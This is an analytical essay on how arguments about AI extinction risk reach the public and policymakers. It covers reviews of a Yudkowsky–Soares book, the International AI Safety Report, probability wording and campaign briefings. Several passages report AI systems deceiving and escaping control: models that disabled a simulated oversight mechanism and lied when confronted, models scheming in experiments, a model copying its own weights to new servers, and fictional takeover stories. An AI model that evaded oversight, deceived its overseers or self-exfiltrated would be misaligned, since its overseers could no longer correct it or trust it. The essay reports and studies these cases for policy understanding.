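Yudkowsky and Soares then imagine Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users happily engaged. In the simplest case, a superintelligent Mink puts people in cages and forces them to chat. With one complication, it prefers artificial chat partners and kills the real ones. With another, it finds that strings of nonsense satisfy it more than any conversation, much as opioids can satisfy people more than ordinary pleasures. Readers see how quickly a goal can drift from its target, which an abstract statement about drives would not convey. But the examples are invented, so they can't show how likely the drift is.

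The supplement adds a third version. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, MIRI compares the impulses of today's AIs to a squirrel's and guesses that a superintelligence will pass through a stage with many such shallow drives. It also claims more broadly that any method of growing a superintelligence, even one with no parallel in biology, will probably run into complications.

| Version | Why the goals go wrong | Main example |
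|---|---|---|
| Early posts | People can't write down everything they value | An AI that values happiness but not freedom |
| Book | Training produces drives that match the intended goal only in familiar situations | Sweet food, birth control, Mink |
| Supplement | Any way of growing an AI is messy | A squirrel's instincts |

The comparison with evolution has drawn the most criticism. Kraus objects that evolution had no engineer. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope responds to an earlier interview in which Yudkowsky used ice cream as his example. Pope argues that evolution could not select against a taste for ice cream because our ancestors had none, whereas developers can penalize an AI when it does something wrong. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes comparing gradient descent to a breeder's work instead of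 natural selection.

In the supplement, MIRI insists that developers are acting like natural selection, not like an engineer. But breeders don't understand genes either, and they have produced dogs that mostly like people. No breeder, however, has seen how a dog would behave if it became much cleverer than its owner. The breeding analogy makes the intended goals look easier to reach, but it doesn't refute the third step of the argument.

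Present-day AI should offer some evidence about which analogy is better. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, a podcast interview, Greenberg (2025) asked Soares whether the better behaviour of each new model was a good sign. Soares answered that either developers are succeeding in making AIs care about the right things, or the AIs care about strange things that overlap with the right ones during training. Both theories predict helpful chatbots, so their helpfulness is not evidence for either. But he thought chatbots' misbehaviour was some evidence for strange drives.

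The two halves of this answer don't fit together perfectly. If misbehaviour is evidence of strange drives, then less misbehaviour than expected must be at least slight evidence against them. It could be very weak, since developers can train away visible failures without changing the underlying drives.

### Two sentences on fast takeoff

*More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's review for the magazine Asterisk, made the most serious charge against the book. Collier, who also worries about superintelligence, said the book's argument relies on fast takeoff, a rapid jump from below human ability to far above it, but the book gives the idea two sentences in the introduction and doesn't defend it.

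Rapid self-improvement had been central to the older writing. In the typical scenario, as *Foom & Doom 1* summarises it, a small team's system improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. In the new book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that "humanity only gets one shot at the real test". Collier thinks this assumes that existing AIs are too unlike a superintelligence to teach us anything about it. She argues that if AI improves continuously, even fairly fast, people will have more than one chance. She found the book less coherent than the posts from nearly twenty years earlier and advised newcomers to read those instead.

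Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. Harms, who works at MIRI, agrees, and says seeing how the argument works without it was one of the most useful things about the book. In the book's story, Sable chooses to wait until it controls the planet before improving itself into a superintelligence. Harms says Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story this way on purpose.

MIRI's supplement page *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* answers "Probably", but adds that the speed "doesn't affect the outcome". On this account, the argument only requires that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass us, and a jump would matter mainly because it would leave less time to react.

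The page explains why steady progress could still end in a jump. A nuclear chain reaction grows or dies out depending on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. If a reaction starts with a million neutrons and each produces 0.99, about 43 are left after a thousand generations, but if each produces 1.01, there are about 21 billion. Adding a little uranium can push the reaction past this threshold without changing anything about the individual neutrons. MIRI suspects that intelligence has thresholds too, because human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains and otherwise look much the same.

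The brain size example is weaker than the neutron example. By MIRI's figures, AI models grew about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, using an unofficial estimate for GPT-4. That is at least five successive increases as large as the one from chimpanzee to human brains, yet MIRI's page describes progress as looking incremental from some points of view. A sudden jump could still come from something other than size, and MIRI suggests better long-term memory or AIs that build smarter AIs.

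In the supplement, MIRI defends fast takeoff but says the book's conclusion doesn't depend on it. The story of Sable makes that claim harder to believe. Sable becomes dangerous after the company introduces "parallel scaling", a fictional technique that makes it much cleverer when it runs on more chips. Astral Codex Ten objects that this one assumption turns a world of many slowly improving AIs into one where a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous. Collier points to the sentence in which "a new sort of mind begins to think" overnight. Defenders replied to her that earlier versions of Sable had already thought about escaping but weren't clever enough to do it. That reading is possible, but if two well-informed reviewers saw a sudden jump in a story meant to show that no jump is needed, less informed readers probably saw one too.

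### What follows if progress is slow

In the discussion under Harms's reply, Collier withdrew her strongest wording, that the book needs a classic intelligence explosion, and said only that its scenario needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first human-level AI and the systems before it. She argued that gradual progress might make us safe, though she did not claim it would, and said that Yudkowsky and Soares had set out to show that it couldn't.

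Harms compares a superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth. We may know a lot about spacecraft, but we get only one attempt at deflecting the asteroid, because a miss is fatal. Experience with weaker AIs is valuable practice on an easier problem, but it doesn't give anyone a second attempt at the hard one.

One commenter rejected this picture altogether. If AI systems take over more and more work over many years, there may never be a single system on which everything depends. The commenter compared this to a world in which genetically enhanced people gradually take the best jobs, and no particular person is "the superhuman". Developers could release imperfect systems, see how they fail and fix the next ones. Another commenter answered that people could also lose control gradually, and pass the point of no return long before anything looks like a takeover. For example, governments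 will find it harder to stop AI once share prices and companies depend on it.

The disagreement depends less on how fast AI improves than on whether lessons from one system apply to the next. As a made-up example, suppose slow progress produces ten successive systems, each capable of taking over the world if misaligned and each with a 5% chance of doing so. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. More such systems mean more chances to fail, which supports Harms. But if developers learn enough from each success to halve the risk from the next system, the chance of surviving all ten is about 90%.

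Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares address this in the supplement, where they write that an AI too weak to kill anyone is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. They compare relying on tests of weaker AI to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth, although engineers have landed spacecraft on Mars after losing several. Kraus asks why there should be such a clean break between the two kinds of AI.

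Collier also doubts that any level of intelligence is enough on its own to take over the world, because success would depend on what everyone else can do at the time. Biologists told her that inventing the kinds of new weapons found in such stories would take many slow experiments, however clever the designer. Kraus similarly objects that when Sable appears in the story, it can solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, yet its makers run no real safety tests and governments have no meaningful rules on AI.

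As Harms argues, a misaligned superintelligence could be catastrophic whether it takes two days or twenty years to arrive. But Collier is right that the book's conclusion, near-certain extinction, is harder to support without fast takeoff. If superintelligence takes twenty years to arrive, that conclusion also requires that people won't learn enough from weaker systems in time. Fast takeoff would have been a strong reason to accept this premise, but Yudkowsky and Soares support it mostly with analogies to space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. Harms conceded to Collier that the book "fails to provide an argument that it's certain" that superintelligence would kill us. Leaving out fast takeoff is therefore a larger loss than Hawking's leaving out equations, since his conclusions remained as strong as before.

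### The condition missing from the title

The book's main claim is narrower than its title. Yudkowsky and Soares write that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. Soares keeps this condition when he speaks. When Greenberg opened the interview by asking whether superhuman AI would kill us all, Soares included it in his first sentence.

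The title leaves out the condition that superintelligence is built with today's methods. That would be hard to fit into six words, and few people would expect a title to state every condition, but omitting this one changes the meaning more than most. "If anyone builds it with today's methods, everyone dies" is an argument for better methods, but without the condition it becomes an argument for never building superintelligence. That isn't Yudkowsky and Soares's view. According to Harms, both think a wiser and better-informed world could and should build it safely.

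The title follows from the claim only if whoever builds the first superintelligence will still be using methods much like today's. Suppose someone thinks that disaster is 95% likely with such methods and 20% likely with much better ones, and that the two situations are equally probable. The overall risk is then 57.5%, which is terrifying but well short of the certainty that "everyone dies".

Someone who reads only the cover won't learn of the condition about current techniques, and Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes omit it inside the book too. Collier quotes one such sentence: "If anyone anywhere builds superintelligence, everyone everywhere dies." She reads the book as arguing that future techniques will also be inadequate because the problem is too hard. Harms thinks it would be "dumb" to defend the book by saying that it only covers current techniques, since what matters is how good the techniques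 are when someone builds a superintelligence. So both think the condition does little to defend the book.

The subtitle was easier to soften than the title. Yudkowsky and Soares's book is subtitled *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* in the United States and *The Case Against Superintelligent AI* in Britain. The British subtitle presents the book as an argument rather than a certainty.

Yudkowsky himself is almost as certain as the title suggests. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. Others defend a much lower number. In the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one side argued that the optimists have to be right about several things at once and can hardly be more than 90% sure of all of them, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. The other side pointed out that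 the book does not argue for a 10% chance. A 10% chance of extinction would justify drastic action by most people's standards, so the weaker claim might have been enough and would have been much easier to defend.

### Recommended by people who disagree with it

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten puts the chance of catastrophe below 25%. He disliked the Sable story and doubted that the treaty was achievable. But he said he would be comfortable recommending the book to ordinary people as an introduction, because most of them have heard at most a few sentences of the argument.

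Other specialists reacted similarly. Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that the physicist Michael Nielsen gave the book five stars while seeing "significant holes in the central argument". The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agreed with about 90% of it and rejected some of the steps, but thought other reasons were enough to reach the same conclusions. If Byrnes is right, the conclusions hold despite the bad steps, but a reader who has only the book can't replace those steps with better reasons.

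Collier argued that raising awareness was not reason enough to recommend the book. "Details matter," she wrote, because slightly different stories about how AI takes over lead to different policies. If danger comes suddenly, from one system that nothing else can watch or contain, very strict limits on chips make sense. If many systems become dangerous over several years, governments might do better to test them, pay for safety research and use some AIs to monitor others. Harms replied that the book allows for thousands of superhuman AIs, and that the chip limit would affect few people. The chips in question cost about $30,000 each, so eight cost about $240,000.

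Each recommendation can be sensible for a different kind of reader. Someone new to AI risk will learn the main ideas from the book and won't soon have to enforce a policy based on them. But a legislator deciding between a ban and a testing programme needs more detail on the premise that the book treats most briefly.

Each of Kraus's three unsettled questions bears on a different policy. The first is how hard alignment is, which determines how much research could achieve. The second is whether a misaligned AI would win, which depends partly on how well laboratories guard their viruses and companies guard their models. Governments can improve both. The third is what happens before superintelligence arrives, which determines whether there will be time for research or better security. Kraus expects lost jobs, scams and perhaps attacks with biological weapons to alarm the public before then. Yudkowsky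 and Soares answer in the supplement that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks", a claim that Kraus says would need a book of its own.

Other reviewers wanted more argument, plainer style or both. Transformer's *Book Review* criticized the book's "torturous sentence structures", poorly explained technical terms and five unnecessary pages on nuclear reactors and Chernobyl. The reviewer also asked why a superintelligence would wipe us out when humans have kept monkeys around. A commenter defending the book pointed to a page of the supplement that answers the same question about horses, and said it is hard to address everything in 233 pages. That is true, but the reviewer still had the question after finishing the book. A blogger's *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expressed disappointment at not finding a detailed account of how modern AI works.

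### Bestseller lists, blurbs and a video

Yudkowsky and Soares's book was an instant New York Times bestseller, and The New Yorker and The Guardian put it among the best books of the year. The bestseller list is an imperfect measure of new readers, however, because Soares used his announcement to ask LessWrong readers, many of whom already knew the argument, to preorder the book. He explained that preorders count towards first-week sales, and his publishers had told him that 10,000 would give the book a good chance of making the list.

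The book also reached people with experience of government. MIRI's *Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes comments from Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and several former security officials. Their endorsements vary. Jon Wolfsthal, a former adviser to the president on national security, called it a compelling case that superhuman AI "would almost certainly" wipe out humanity. Suzanne Spaulding, once an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, said only that the issue demands attention. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who set up the Pentagon's centre for AI, is sceptical that AI is heading towards human extinction, but thought the proposals deserved serious consideration. His comment is the most informative of the three because he judges the argument and the policy separately.

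In March 2026 the careers charity 80,000 Hours released a video based on the book. 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* says that the video's makers interviewed Soares for five hours, and also interviewed a serving member of the US Congress and a former senior AI adviser to Donald Trump. They found that the interviewees reacted very differently to the book's claims. The video retells the story of Sable, further simplifying an account that was already simplified. Its makers handled this better than most by linking, on a companion page, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, to an account of what they changed in the story and why, to Yudkowsky's older writing and to critics of the book.

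The interview shows that at least one serving politician engaged with the book's claims, but there is no clear case of a politician changing a vote or drafting a bill because of the book. The former officials' praise was meant to help sell the book, and it doesn't show whether they could restate the argument or say what would make it fail. No one seems to have tested ordinary readers before and after they read it.

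### One reader's before and after

The closest thing to such a test is a single review, *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, by someone with a background in social science and national security who had thought little about AI risk. The reviewer recorded their beliefs before and after reading the book. Beforehand, they considered extinction from AI exotic and suspected that executives talked about it to make their products sound impressive. Afterwards, they were "really just not sure". They found Yudkowsky and Soares sincere, partly because the ban the two call for would cost AI companies money. They were also persuaded that nobody knows where the dangerous threshold lies, so companies could cross it by accident.

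The reader then restated the argument in five steps, most of them accurately, which is evidence of understanding that sales figures don't provide. They enjoyed the book but found the analogies hard to use, writing, "The trouble with analogies is that they don't tell me where to stop." For example, Yudkowsky and Soares present sucralose, a sweetener with no calories, as a case of people escaping evolution's aims. The reader pointed out that overeating harms health and fertility, so a sweetener that helps people avoid it arguably brings them closer to those aims.

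The reader found the same gap as Collier, without mentioning her. Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into a time before AI can kill us and a time after, and the reader asked why there should be no period in between when an AI might attack and lose. Such an AI might not be wise enough to wait, since people of ordinary intelligence often start fights too early. The reader looked for an explanation and could only guess at one.

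The treaty disappointed the reader most, because international cooperation was the subject they knew. The book often compares AI to nuclear weapons but doesn't mention the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The plan failed in conditions the reader considered more favourable than today's. A diplomat or defence official would probably notice the same omission.

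The reader's most revealing question was why an AI would want to survive at all; they "just couldn't find an argument about the issue". The answer, instrumental convergence, is that an AI can't pursue whatever else it wants if someone switches it off. Harms quotes a summary that lists self-preservation among the book's central points, so Yudkowsky and Soares had not cut this premise, but an attentive reader of the whole book still missed it.

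## The International AI Safety Report: summaries for policymakers

Yoshua Bengio, who signed both of the one-sentence statements on AI risk, leads the International AI Safety Report. It is written for governments that disagree about AI policy, and it doesn't recommend any particular policy. Its aim is more modest than that of Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote for the public and wanted a treaty.

The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned the report to give officials a common account of the science. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio's team published two short updates in between, in October and November 2025, because AI changes too quickly for a yearly report.

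### Who writes it and who checks it

More than 30 people wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which went through several rounds of review. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society then commented on the whole text. The company reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose products the report assesses. The writers decided which comments to accept, and Bengio had final responsibility.

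According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a panel member. The 29 countries include China and India but not the United States, where most of the leading AI labs are based.

The panel gave "technical feedback only" and doesn't endorse any policy. A disclaimer adds that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any other contributor or any government. Governments approve the summary for policymakers of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line, whereas they can't remove sentences from Bengio's report and haven't agreed to its wording.

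### Following one finding from the laboratory to the minister

The eight-page chapter on loss of control covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Some of its evidence comes from laboratory experiments. In one study, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements when confronted.

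Bengio and colleagues mention both the instruction and the simulation, which matters because a model told to succeed no matter what may not have developed a goal of its own. But they don't say how often the models behaved this way.

The summaries are less careful with METR's graph. They say that the time horizons on which agents "can autonomously operate" have doubled every seven months since 2019. This confuses how long a task takes a human with how long the AI works, the first misreading on METR's list, and omits the 50% success rate and the limit to software tasks. The list of key developments at the front of the report is better, saying that agents can "reliably" complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. "Reliably" probably means 80% of the time, since METR had estimated GPT-5's horizon at 25 minutes for that success rate, but a minister might take it to mean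 nearly always.

In the chapter's more careful version of the argument, loss of control would require AI systems that could undermine human control, have a tendency to use that ability, and are deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. Some experts think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible. Others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The table shows which parts of this appear in the executive summary and in the forewords by two ministers.

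| | Chapter | Executive summary | Ministers' forewords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | Marginalisation or extinction of humanity | No clear path to regaining control | Not mentioned |
| Expert disagreement | Both sides, with reasons | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| What it would take | Ability, tendency and opportunity | Ability | Not mentioned |
| Current systems | Early signs of the relevant abilities, but not enough | Lack the abilities, but are improving | Not mentioned |
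| Probability | None | None | None |

The executive summary has only three sentences on loss of control, but lack of space doesn't fully explain the omissions, because the summary does mention that economists disagree about the size of future effects on jobs. A minister who reads only the summary will therefore learn that experts disagree about employment, but not that they consider extinction a possible outcome or that they disagree about it. The summary also omits opportunity, the condition that governments can influence most directly, by limiting what AI systems may access and do.

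Most of the omissions here make the risk look smaller, unlike the omission of one of Carlsmith's premises. Leaving out the sceptics makes it look larger, but this has little effect on readers who don't know that anyone fears extinction.

Journalists shortened the finding again. The heise article *AI Safety Report 2026* reported that AI systems had become better at operating autonomously, "although the risk of loss of control still exists". That is defensible if it refers to future systems, but readers would naturally apply it to current ones, which Bengio and colleagues say lack the abilities that loss of control would require.

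The ministers' forewords to the report don't mention its eight-page chapter on this danger. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, looks forward to "security, opportunity and growth". Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, comes closer to the subject by praising "if-then" commitments, in which companies promise specific precautions if their models become dangerous enough. Forewords are short and ceremonial, so they reveal little about what either minister understood. Still, Rishi Sunak quoted the 22-word extinction statement, which covers much the same danger, in a speech.

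### Putting odds into words

Governments had trouble with vaguely worded risks long before AI. In March 1951 American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". The head of the State Department's planning staff asked one of them, Sherman Kent, what odds they had in mind. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalls answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This shocked the questioner, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

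Kent proposed a table of five terms, each with a range of odds. He wanted to reserve "possible" for events that nobody had enough evidence to put odds on, and to forbid phrases such as "serious possibility". Colleagues he called the "poets" objected that this gave language a false precision. He never got the table printed in the estimates.

Ten years after the Yugoslav estimate, a similar phrase caused trouble at the White House. In February 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro, which became the Bay of Pigs invasion. They concluded that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) reports that the officer who wrote the assessment later put the odds at about three in ten and said he had meant the phrase as a warning. Defense secretary Robert McNamara recalled reading it that way, but the head of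 the Marines thought it meant the plan should work, and President Kennedy came to believe the chiefs had endorsed it. In a workshop described in *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, participants read "fair chance" as anything from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%.

The chiefs had put their doubts in writing. The "fair chance" sentence is the last of 17 conclusions, and earlier ones warn that without a popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, the Cuban army could eventually destroy the landing force. Officials repeated the short phrase but forgot the conditions. The chiefs also added to the problem by giving a favourable assessment of the chances of initial military success. A clear number might have changed Kennedy's decision, but it wouldn't have changed the advice of McNamara, who understood that the plan would probably fail and still thought it was the best opportunity the United States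 would get.

The IPCC has adopted something like Kent's remedy. The table sets its scale beside his.

| IPCC term | Probability | Kent's term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Over 99% | | |
| Very likely | Over 90% | Almost certain | 87–99% |
| Likely | Over 66% | Probable | 63–87% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | Probably not | 20–40% |
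| Very unlikely | Under 10% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% | | |

A scale helps only if people read the words as its authors intended. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested this on 223 volunteers. The volunteers read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, some slightly altered, and estimated the probability that the authors had in mind in each. One group had no guide, another could open the IPCC's table at any time, and two more saw a numerical range beside each term.

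In the two groups without numbers in the sentences, the median reading of "very likely" was 86%, slightly below the IPCC's range. The median for "very unlikely" was 33%, more than three times the IPCC's upper limit. Access to the table helped only a little. Printing the range beside the term moved the medians to 90% and 17% and reduced the share of readings outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%.

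A later study by Budescu's group covered about 10,000 people in 24 countries. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% understood the probability terms as the IPCC intended, and 40% did when they saw the numbers. In both studies, people underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones. Overestimating low probabilities matters more for AI, because an official who reads that human extinction is "very unlikely" may think this means a one-in-three chance.

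The words can also give a false impression of the scientists. *How the UN’s language around climate change risks is ‘eroding’ public trust* (2025) reports that in a survey of more than 4,000 people in Britain, some of the IPCC's terms made scientists seem "divided" and their predictions "extreme or implausible".

Expressing probabilities as numbers also causes problems. In 2011 President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a particular compound in Pakistan. According to Friedman, the answers ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%, and Obama said the debate had produced "not more certainty but more confusion". Words might have hidden the advisers' disagreement, but having numbers didn't show Obama how to resolve it.

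Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on loss of control "varies greatly" and that its likelihood is uncertain, without using a fixed scale or numbers. They are more specific about how fast AI will improve, and include forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios that range from stagnation to acceleration.

The summaries treat loss of control much as Kent treated events without usable odds, which he called "possible." Leaving out a single number is reasonable, because none could fairly represent experts whose estimates of catastrophe run from about 1% to over 80%. But the summaries could have included the range. "Varies greatly" could also describe a split between 1% and 5%, which would call for a very different response from officials.

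### When a machine writes the summary

The report runs to about 150 pages before its references, so a busy official may ask a chatbot to summarise it. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from scientific and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They checked whether each summary dropped a quantity ("75% of patients" became "patients"), put a past result in the present tense, or turned a finding into advice.

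Of the 100 medical abstracts in Peters and Chin-Yee's sample, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When ChatGPT-4o summarised them, 65 of its summaries did, and 80 did when the prompt also told it to avoid inaccuracies. Across different prompts and sets of texts, the three worst models overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, while Anthropic's Claude models didn't differ significantly from the original abstracts. For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared machine summaries with summaries by human experts. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the machine summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

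Peters and Chin-Yee didn't check whether the broader claims were true, and a change from "reduced" to "reduces" is often harmless. It matters more in research on loss of control, where many findings concern one model in one artificial setting. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. A summary might shorten this to "AI agents pursue the wrong goals outside training", which applies a finding about one agent to all AI agents.

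The models in that study are now old, but newer ones have a related problem. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) tested six leading systems on 40 research questions taken from newly accepted papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but stated this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps between their judgements and their answers. When Zyskind built the answers from GPT-6 Astra's separate judgements, 95% stated plainly that the question was unstudied. So it may help to ask a chatbot separately what remains unknown, instead of telling it to be accurate.

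*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a language model rated a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section. The test used one model and a small set of journals. But if the pattern holds for government reports, a chatbot given only the executive summary will be working from the version with the fewest caveats.

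Some caveats may disappear even earlier. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that cautious wording in machine learning abstracts fell by 22.8% after researchers began to use language models. The models may have removed cautious wording, but academic style might also have changed for other reasons.

### What the caution costs and what it buys

Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, and some of it was soon out of date. They write that agents "reliably fail on longer tasks" and that long-term autonomous operation isn't yet feasible. By November 2026, the leading models' time horizon had reached about a working week. An official who opens the report now can't tell which of its reassurances still hold, though the longer time horizon doesn't mean that those models could escape human control. At the recent pace, time horizons grow about tenfold between editions. More short updates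 would help if officials know to look for them.

The three-page summary's omissions are a larger problem than the report's length, because few officials need the whole report. Fixing them wouldn't make the summary much longer. One sentence would be enough to explain that experts disagree about whether loss of control could ever happen, and that some think it could lead to human extinction.

Committees can also agree by leaving out whatever their members dispute. The missing probabilities and the thin summary are consistent with this, though outsiders can't tell whether the writers were avoiding an argument or saving space. The chapter does cover the dispute. Geoffrey Hinton, who takes extinction very seriously, was a senior adviser. So was Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a "normal technology", and Sayash Kapoor, his co-author on that argument, was in the writing group. The involvement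 of people who disagree this much makes the text harder to dismiss as one camp's propaganda, even if none of them vouches for every sentence.

Officials from Britain and China can cite the same page without accepting each other's policies. Campaigners also use the report when they meet legislators. Keeping science apart from policy may also protect it from the suspicion that nuclear winter attracted when Sagan presented a climate model together with a plan for disarmament. There is less evidence that the report has changed a decision. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the launch announcement, says the findings "will inform discussions" at that month's summit in India, but this was only a hope. The absence of an American nominee also matters, because the United States has the most power over the AI companies.

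### An eight-page alternative

American policymakers have a much shorter guide in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a May 2026 briefing book by Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim. The Federation of American Scientists published it as part of a joint project with the Future of Life Institute. The book opens with the disagreement that Bengio's executive summary leaves out, over whether AI is mostly hype, a path to superintelligence, or a powerful but normal technology that institutions will absorb over decades.

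Reddie, Stephenson and Lim then divide risk into threat (who might act, and why), vulnerability (where systems could fail) and consequence (how bad the result would be). This works well for their main example, cyberattacks, in which AI gives existing criminals and governments better tools. It fits loss of control less well, because the threat would be the AI itself, and the framework doesn't explain why an AI would have harmful goals. They write only that AI systems far more capable than humans "may not be controllable". Their endnote on the superintelligence view lists a magazine-style article, the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and AI 2027. The Statement is a one-sentence demand and AI 2027 is a story, and a staff member who follows up the endnote won't find a list of premises.

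Unlike Bengio, they recommend policies. They want the government to gain technical expertise, test AI systems under realistic conditions, watch for sudden advances, put stricter controls on the most capable systems and prepare for failures. They say these measures make sense under different views of AI's future. Most of them probably do, but someone who expects an uncontrollable superintelligence soon would find them far too weak. Reddie, Stephenson and Lim acknowledge elsewhere that people with this view may want "a revolutionary regulatory approach". The recommendations don't include a prohibition on superintelligence, although the Future of Life Institute itself organised the call for one.

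The most useful part may be a list of five questions for policymakers to ask anyone who proposes a policy on AI. One is what evidence would change the person's mind, and another is whether that evidence will arrive in time to act on it. Some of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study said they would change their minds if an independent investigation found that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Bengio and colleagues report that by 2025, in a laboratory, one model had copied what it was told were its own code and weights to new servers, but models still couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power.

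## Briefing legislators: a British campaign and an American field experiment

Someone who briefs a legislator in person can notice when an explanation fails and try another, which isn't possible with a briefing book. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, has relied on such meetings to win over British politicians. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings that García Martínez gave, usually with a colleague, between September 2024 and February 2026. She met parliamentarians in 126 of them and only their staff in the other 14. Members of the House of Commons made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

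After the first phase, García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, estimated that 80–85% of parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI and mostly used ChatGPT occasionally for tasks such as drafting a speech. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures have two to four, and some members of the House of Lords have none. A 45-minute briefing therefore gives them information that nobody in the office has time to research.

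ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament, so it emailed politicians directly and kept writing to anyone who didn't answer. The politicians who accepted a meeting were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the emails, and the results below apply only to people like them.

### The pitch, step by step

García Martínez adapts each briefing to the listener, but she puts the famous names first and explains how AI works before claiming that it can scheme. The table lists her main points and what makes each one convincing.

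| What the parliamentarian hears | What carries it |
|---|---|
| Leading scientists and AI executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction | Authority |
| AI is "grown, not built", so even its developers don't understand it well | Analogy, plus a remark by Anthropic's chief executive |
| Companies are building agents as well as tools | Authority (a minister's speech) |
| Scientists and governments take loss of control seriously | Authority |
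| AI models have schemed in experiments | Evidence |
| Makers of bridges, drugs and aircraft must first show that they are safe | Analogy |
| The public wants regulation | Polls and press coverage |

García Martínez opens by showing a parliamentarian the list of signatories and waiting while they read it. Some remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." She then asks what could worry the people who are building the technology, and starts her explanation from there. Opening with the claim that AI could cause human extinction would invite the question "How so?", and she thinks a campaigner lacks the standing to answer it convincingly.

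Some experimental evidence supports starting with expert opinion. In *Does Expert Opinion Matter to Politicians*, Gain describes a study in which policymakers moved towards expert opinion even when it contradicted their party's usual view. Those who had agreed least at the start moved the most. But a listener can defer to experts without understanding anything said afterwards.

The authorities also overlap. To show that loss of control is a mainstream concern, García Martínez cites the International AI Safety Report and a 2025 speech by Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. Kyle based his warning on the report, which Yoshua Bengio leads. Bengio is also one of the two scientists she singles out on the list of signatories. A parliamentarian may therefore count the report, the speech and Bengio's signature as three independent warnings, although they are closely connected.

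When a parliamentarian suspects executives are exaggerating to attract investment, the campaigner points to Hinton's departure from Google and to employees who were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares so they could speak.

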